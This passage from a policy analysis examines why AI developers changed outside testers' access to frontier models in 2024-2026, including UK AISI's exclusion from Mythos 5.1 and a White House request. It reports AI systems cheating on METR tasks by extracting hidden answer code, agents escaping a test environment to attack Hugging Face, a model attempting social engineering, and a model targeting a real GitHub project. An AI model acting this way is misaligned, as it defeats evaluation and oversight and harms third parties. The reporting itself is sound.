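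The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This removed the immediate threat of an executive mandate, though Congress could still impose one by law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the lack of a licensing regime but warned that the administration should not use the order to punish companies for political reasons. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, similarly worried that officials could use the testing partnerships to press companies to change their products or terms of service.

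### The unpublished framework and the public accord

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to complete the testing process and the framework. The administration had declined to release the framework that resulted in August, and concern about this was growing by early September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not look up how long the government expected to have access to a model, or whether a company that joined had to keep other testers out until the government had finished.

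Secrecy weakens the forestalling hypothesis less for government testers than for private ones. The officials who would draft a mandatory order already know how much access each company gives, so a developer could impress them without public disclosure. Members of Congress, who would have to pass a law, might know much less.

On September 29, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the next agreement, a public one that the White House called an accord on "Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

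The accord gives government testers no new access, and an auditor may examine a company's procedures without running its models. But an external auditor was one of the main requirements of the FRONTIER Act, then before Congress. Companies that signed the accord could argue that they had already accepted the idea behind the bill, while avoiding its licensed verifiers and daily fines.

The forestalling hypothesis would predict this, but Trump had a similar motive. He opposed binding limits on AI and could use the accord to show that his administration was acting on safety without them. The promise was also easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to make, since both had already pledged to embed outside evaluators. It may have required more of Meta and xAI, depending on what they were already doing.

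### How UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1

Until September 2026, UK AISI was among the best-placed testers of Anthropic's most dangerous models. In April, ministers told companies in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that the institute's tests had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than other models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and its sister model, Fable, before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

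That same month, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls, after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the government had lifted the controls by June 30, but that Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the American government expanded early access to end the dispute.

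This is the clearest known case of a developer offering a government more access to escape a binding restriction. It supports one part of the forestalling hypothesis, that developers will trade access for relief. However, the restriction already existed and came from the executive branch, so the case does not show that companies would respond the same way to a bill that might never pass.

British officials were already worried that they might be next to lose access. The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

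On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. It did not give the model to UK AISI. ITPro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Financial Times, cited by ITPro, reported that similar American organisations did receive access.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute's exclusion in a published letter. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic's launch announcement likewise limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations". The exclusion therefore applied to all organisations outside the United States, not only UK AISI.

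Anthropic's reason for withholding the model from the institute is not documented. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British government source quoted by Minval Politika said that some officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the American administration's request, but nobody had confirmed this. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that Anthropic withheld the model because of a White House request, but it cited no document or named official.

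The best clue is Anthropic's announcement, in which the company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to expand access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. So the government had some part in deciding who would get the model next. This matches the June order, which invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. But coordination doesn't show that the government prohibited access abroad. Anthropic might also have kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States without any request, to avoid another clash like the one in June.

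OpenAI's actions during the same days make a blanket American ban less likely. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, "only last week", before its public release. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra but not Mythos 5.1, or they may have been stricter with Anthropic because of the June dispute, or OpenAI may have been more willing to allow testing. The two companies also faced somewhat different decisions, because Astra was heading for public release while Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected partners.

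### The White House request and its reversal

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover those models.

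Nobody published this request, but the evidence for it is better than the evidence for one about Mythos 5.1. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both were anonymous, but they worked for different governments and neither disputed that the request existed. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

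The American official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it went well beyond the step-changes that Sacks had expected the June order to cover. The policy might also explain the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. But UK AISI had tested Astra before release, so either American officials had finished with Astra first or they had not applied the policy consistently.

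The government initiated this restriction. The order was voluntary and did not empower the White House to stop a company from sharing a model with an ally, so OpenAI and Anthropic could in theory have refused. But Anthropic had spent part of June unable to offer its best models to foreigners, and Politico reported that it appeared to be going along with the request. OpenAI's response is less clear.

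The loss of access in September is poor evidence that the companies had stopped trying to please legislators. The request concerned foreign testers specifically, and METR, an independent American tester, lists a partnership with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 that same month. A company that had lost interest in outside testing would probably have cut back its work with METR too. UK AISI had also continued to receive models for well over a year while the British government was not close to passing a frontier AI law.

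The request may have had limited practical effect for models that were already public. By September 24, UK AISI could use Opus 5.5 through an ordinary customer account. But it would have needed Anthropic's help to test a version without safeguards, and it could no longer influence the decision to release the model.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its position. According to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

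Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together. He said UK AISI was already evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced Argon by then, so his statement does not show that testing began before the first customers had it.

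Narayan spoke of *retaining* access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of it. Most press reports described a reversal. Both accounts can be right if the White House asked companies to hold models back and then changed its mind before UK AISI had missed many of them. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is on record as missing. Narayan did not say whether the institute had since received it.

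He was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. Press accounts of his speech mention no written guarantee, so a later White House request could presumably block access again.

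Some British politicians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly. A British law requiring companies to submit models to UK AISI would give the institute a firmer claim to access. But if Washington repeated its request, the companies would have to disobey one of the two governments or keep the model off the British market.

Anthropic and UK AISI kept working together after the reversal. On October 23 they published a joint review of a July test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real software project. The review concerned an older model, so it does not show whether Anthropic had given the institute its newest one.

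## Other explanations for the changes in access

UK AISI's difficulties in September 2026 came at least partly from a White House request, not from companies losing interest in outside testing. Other changes in access may also have had little to do with the threat of legislation. Five other explanations are plausible: competition between developers, more dangerous models, new legal duties, testers' limits, and the security incidents of summer 2026.

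### Faster releases and competition

Competition could explain some of the changes, because a rival may overtake a finished model while it waits for testers. A developer in a hurry will shorten every step before launch, including its own tests. It will also release models more often, so outside testers with limited staff will cover a smaller share of them. Competition should affect the depth of access less, since letting a tester read the raw chain of thought need not delay a launch.

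The lead in AI has changed quickly since early 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of models' capabilities. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Testing a finished model for the EU Code's 20 business days would take up four of those weeks. The median somewhat exaggerates the competition between companies, because a company's new model sometimes replaced its own older one and Epoch AI counts even a tiny increase in score as a change of leader.

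Individual companies also released models more quickly. According to Epoch AI's release dates, 98 days passed between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the next four gaps, up to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, were 28, 56, 28 and 49 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 came 70 days later, and Opus 4.8 came 42 days after that.

The pace of OpenAI's releases could explain why outside evaluators covered fewer launches. METR lists no evaluation in partnership with OpenAI between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In those seven months, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

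People inside the industry also blame competition. According to The Decoder, sources for the Financial Times report of April 2025 said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying of the developers, "they're all in a rush". More than 1,200 employees of leading developers later signed an open letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which describes every company as under "intense competitive pressure". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

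Competition does not explain METR's testing time nearly as well. The table compares that time with the gap since the previous OpenAI model that METR evaluated.

| Model | Days since the previous model's release | METR's time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 122 (GPT-4o) | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 72 (o1) | 7 days |
| o3 | 48 (GPT-4.5) | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | 113 (o3) | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 (GPT-5) | Two weeks |

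METR had at least twice as long to test o3 as o1-preview. If rapid releases were reducing its testing time, it should have had the most time with o1-preview and the least with o3. But the gap between releases is only a rough measure of haste. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, nearly four months before releasing it, so it may have had more time to spare for testers. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led the index for 84 days, which may have made OpenAI more impatient.

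### More dangerous models

When a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, its developer has more reason to want an outside assessment, and governments have more reason to ask for access. If this explains the changes, testers should get more time and deeper access when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, and government testers should gain the most.

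Some of the evidence is consistent with the explanation that outside access grew because models became more capable. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI calls the models a "meaningful step up" in hacking ability and treats all three as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. METR had deeper access to Sol, the most capable of the three, than to any earlier OpenAI model. CAISI signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, soon after Mythos had alarmed officials.

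Deeper access also has a technical reason. METR focused more on what Sol could do than on whether it behaved well, because METR thinks limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. METR expects behaviour to matter more as models improve, and judging behaviour requires deeper access to the company's internal systems.

Testing time has not risen with capability, which is the main difficulty with this explanation. CAISI had a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.6 scored much higher on hacking. OpenAI gave METR only six days with o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. Capability also rose almost continuously from 2023 to 2026, so almost any gradual increase in access will seem to fit the explanation. The best evidence for it would be a sudden increase in access to an unusually dangerous model.

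Access can also shrink because a model is dangerous. A developer may refuse to share a model that lacks safeguards because someone could steal and misuse it, and a government may want to keep the model away from foreigners. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, no organisation outside the United States received it.

### Legal duties in place of voluntary promises

Companies might treat a legal standard as sufficient, bringing their testing up to it and dropping any voluntary testing that goes beyond it. Access would then change when a legal duty takes effect, whereas under the forestalling hypothesis it would change when developers begin to fear one.

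The EU Code is the best place to look for this effect, because American law has not required outside testing. If the Code had this effect, signatories should have given testers about 20 business days with each major new model after August 2025. Meta refused to sign, so it had less reason to give testers that time. Signatories might also have stopped inviting outsiders to test small updates, since the Code exempts models similar to ones already assessed.

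GPT-5's timing seems consistent with companies working to the Code's standard. OpenAI released the model five days after the duties began and exactly 20 business days after METR first had access. But every later testing period on Chen's list is two weeks or shorter, so if companies were working to the standard, they were either using its exceptions or falling short of it.

The European Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026, so companies may have waited until then to give testers more time. Chen's list ends in April 2026, so it cannot show whether testers' time increased once the Commission had that power.

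Meta took part in METR's joint assessment of early 2026 even though it had not signed the Code, which is another problem for this explanation. In the United States, SB 53 may have made outside testing more visible since January 2026 without increasing it, because the law requires only disclosure.

### Testers' staff and methods

Some tests may be missing because no tester was available to run them. A small organisation has to turn down some invitations, and a tester whose methods no longer work may prefer to work on something else. Either would reduce the number of models tested before launch, even if developers were still just as willing to grant access.

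TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that METR had 20 employees in 2024 and described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. More testers now do such work, but METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Smaller testers may also lack money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

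METR's best-known test has also begun to give imprecise results for the strongest models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not tell how much more the model could do.

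Four months later, the problem was worse. Excluding runs in which the model cheated, METR estimated 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is about five and a half years of full-time work. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Another week with the model would have solved this problem only if METR could have used the time to build harder tasks that were also harder to cheat on.

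METR's list of evaluations and its page of *Updates* suggest that it moved to other kinds of work. It did no less work with developers in 2026 than in 2025, but much less of it was tied to a launch. In 2025, it published eight pieces of work: six evaluations in partnership with developers, a review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, and a review of an Anthropic risk report. In 2026, up to early November, it published nine: two evaluations in partnership with developers, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the results of two exercises attacking companies' monitoring systems, and the joint assessment.

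Testers' own limits explain the coverage of testing better than they explain its length. METR seemed to think it had too little time with o3, since it wrote that it had done the work in "only three weeks". METR staff also contributed to the AEF-1 standard, which sets a benchmark of 20 business days, according to METR (2025).

A shortage of testers also cannot explain why developers withheld things that would have taken testers little effort to use, such as answers to a checklist. People disagreed about how hard it was for developers to share more. Anthropic's Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that granting basic access is as easy as clicking a button once the arrangements are in place. Both could be right, because making those arrangements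 for the first time can be difficult.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face over several days. Anthropic then disclosed an incident of its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), UK AISI reported that an Anthropic model it was testing had tried to manipulate people through social engineering. A senator demanded information from both companies about their security, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra.

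These incidents gave companies a strong reason to want outside help even if no new law was coming. Their own controls had failed, and customers might no longer believe them when they said the problem was fixed. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Global Security Mag that models going rogue are "an actual business risk". If the incidents drove the change, access should have increased after July 2026, mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, and mainly to the systems that companies use to train and monitor their models.

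The changes in access roughly fit the explanation that companies were worried by their own agents' behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that September to embed outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI agreed to let a six-person Apollo team work inside the company for four months. Apollo's assignment, as quoted by Mowshowitz, includes checking whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, which a company with that worry would want to know.

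But the incidents cannot explain anything that happened before July. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had already opened their best internal models to METR in February and March, which METR called "unprecedented access". The incidents also made legislation more likely. METR's president submitted testimony about them to the US Senate on September 30, so a developer that feared a new law would have had good reason to offer more access around then.

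The incidents could even have reduced some kinds of testing, because the Hugging Face attack began in a safety test. An Anthropic spokesperson said in the report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the field needed stronger, shared standards for building and securing test environments. A company might reasonably refuse to give a model without safeguards to a tester who could not meet such standards.

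### Predictions against the record

The table compares the predictions of all six explanations with the record. In its first row, "time" means how long testers had the model or worked on it, not the time until release.

| Explanation | Time | Depth | Coverage | Hardest fact to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days to three weeks, then fell to two; Anthropic's testers mostly had about a week | METR's access deepened in 2025 and 2026 | METR evaluated fewer launches in 2026; CAISI gained access to more companies | – |
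| Forestalling | Shorter in early 2025, longer from May 2026 | Shallower in early 2025, deeper from May 2026 | Narrower in early 2025, wider from May 2026 | OpenAI gave METR more time and information in 2025 |
| Competition | Shorter as releases speed up | Little change | Smaller share of models | METR had longer with o3, after a short gap, than with o1-preview |
| More dangerous models | Longer after a jump in capability | Deeper after a jump in capability | More government testers | CAISI's week did not lengthen for Opus 4.6 |
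| Legal duties | About 20 business days for EU signatories from August 2025 | Deeper for signatories | All major new models from signatories | Signatories gave several testers much less than 20 days |
| Testers' limits | Short, even if developers offer more | Little change | Fewer launches tested | METR wanted more time than it had |
| Summer incidents | Little change before launches | Deeper from August 2026 | Wider, mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic | Four companies gave METR deep access in early 2026 |

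More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, competition could have reduced the number of models tested while growing danger led developers to reveal more about the ones that mattered most. Three comparisons help distinguish the forestalling hypothesis from these alternatives.

### Testing before the veto

METR's shortest known period of access to an OpenAI model, six days with o1-preview, came while SB 1047 was awaiting the governor's decision. This fits poorly with the forestalling hypothesis, which assumes that developers gave testers generous access before the bill was vetoed and cut it afterwards.

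METR's coverage was limited too. Between Biden's order in October 2023 and the veto 11 months later, it published only two evaluations in partnership with developers. One of them, of GPT-4o, came out 86 days after the model's release. Between January 20 and August 1, 2025, when American pressure was lower, METR published four such evaluations.

Early access was also shallow. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had no right to disclose its findings, there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. These pilots took place before Biden's order, so they show only that later testing started from limited access.

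A defender of the hypothesis could reply that developers wanted to impress lawmakers by having their models tested, however long the tests lasted. Any legislator could read in the news that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, but few would have asked how many days METR had to test a model.

This reply is plausible, but it limits what the hypothesis can explain. If lawmakers did not care about the number of days, the threat of legislation gave developers no reason to offer more days, and its receding could not have caused a later cut. METR's report on o1-preview also came out on launch day, 17 days before the veto. It included the dates of METR's access, so anyone following the bill closely could have found them.

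OpenAI let outsiders test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when no comparable American law was in prospect. This is some evidence against another claim the defender might make, that METR would have had no time with o1-preview without the bill, though nobody can check this claim directly.

### Companies' own tests

If developers invite outside testers mainly to impress lawmakers, a weaker threat of legislation should lead them to cut outside testing first, because they would still need their own tests to find faults. Competition gives them a reason to cut both kinds of testing.

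OpenAI's cuts to safety testing, reported by the Financial Times in April 2025, affected both staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*. City AM adds that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

OpenAI had already rushed its own tests of GPT-4o in spring 2024, when legislative pressure in the United States was higher. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, the company's leaders set the launch date and the safety team squeezed its tests into one week, despite complaints from employees. The team had prepared with practice runs and had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It also planned to launch an earlier, already tested version if it found anything alarming.

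A member of the team told the Post that the week was long enough to complete the tests, but added, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

Weaker government pressure could also explain cuts to companies' internal testing, because that testing was part of what they offered the government. The White House commitments covered testing by staff and outsiders, and Biden's order required companies to report the results of their red-team tests. When OpenAI defended its handling of GPT-4o, it cited both kinds of testing as evidence that it had kept its promises to the White House. The Financial Times report appeared 81 days after Trump repealed the order, so the loss of the reporting duty could have contributed to cuts in both internal and external testing.

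But the order was in force when OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o, so the reply does not explain that episode. It also depends on figures that nobody has published. For example, if staff testing fell from 20 days to 10 while outside testing fell from 20 days to 5, competition and a weaker threat could both have contributed. METR's testing time rose in April 2025, so the cuts did not affect every outside group.

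### The threat of mandatory review

As the forestalling hypothesis predicts, access increased after the press reported in early May 2026 that the White House was considering mandatory review of new models. Three more companies signed agreements with CAISI, and in June OpenAI gave METR deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol than to any earlier model.

The increase in access had begun earlier, however. METR's joint assessment took place in February and March, and by March 3 Anthropic had given METR its unredacted risk report on Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). The biggest step, letting evaluators work inside the companies, came after the summer's incidents. By then, the June order had ruled out the licensing requirement that the companies had most reason to fear from the White House.

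The defender can reply that companies knew about the threat before the public did. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring, and the companies could have expected tougher policy even earlier as their models improved. Congress also kept up the pressure after June. The FRONTIER Act would have required outside audits, so companies could point to their promises of embedded evaluators to argue that a law was unnecessary. OpenAI's agreements also fell short of Sam Altman's promise, which is what one would expect if the company was offering only what it had to.

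This reply is most convincing for the autumn of 2026. It is less convincing for February, because there is no public sign that officials had raised mandatory review with the companies by then. The congressional elections can't have prompted OpenAI's November agreements, because the company had said in October that it was already finalising the contracts. Mowshowitz noted that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign, but a company trying to prevent a law would also act before anyone could force it.

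### Why the effect of the threat cannot be measured

The first obstacle is that there are so few launches that one model can decide the result. METR's time with OpenAI's models is known for one launch before the veto and two between January 20 and August 1, 2025. If o1-preview represents the first launch, the average rises from 6 days to between 11 and 14, depending on which figure for o3 is right. Without o3, it rises only to 7. If o1-mini, which METR had for 12 days, represents the first launch instead, the increase almost disappears.

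Several possible causes also changed at once. GPT-5 came out five days after the EU's duties began and was more capable than its predecessors. In the two months from June 2, 2026, Trump signed his order on testing, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the Commission gained the power to impose fines. There are six explanations to separate, but the length of METR's access to OpenAI's models is known for only five launches, so a statistical model could fit the data perfectly without identifying the cause of any change.

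Comparing Meta, which did not sign the EU Code, with companies that did might isolate the Code's effect, but Meta has not disclosed how long outsiders had to test any of its models. Comparing Britain with the United States would also help if their institutes tested different companies, but they have mostly tested the same ones.

Selective disclosure makes the available figures even harder to use. Suppose a developer always gives three testers 6, 15 and 24 days. In the first year, only the tester with 6 days publishes its figure, as a caveat to its results. In the second year, the developer reports its longest period, 24 days, in a survey. Testing time would seem to have quadrupled, although it had not changed. If the two figures were published in the reverse order, it would seem to have fallen by three-quarters.

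Companies can also influence what testers publish about the depth of their access. As Brundage and colleagues point out, developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. METR conducted a long investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the published version left out some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Apollo has somewhat more protection under its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
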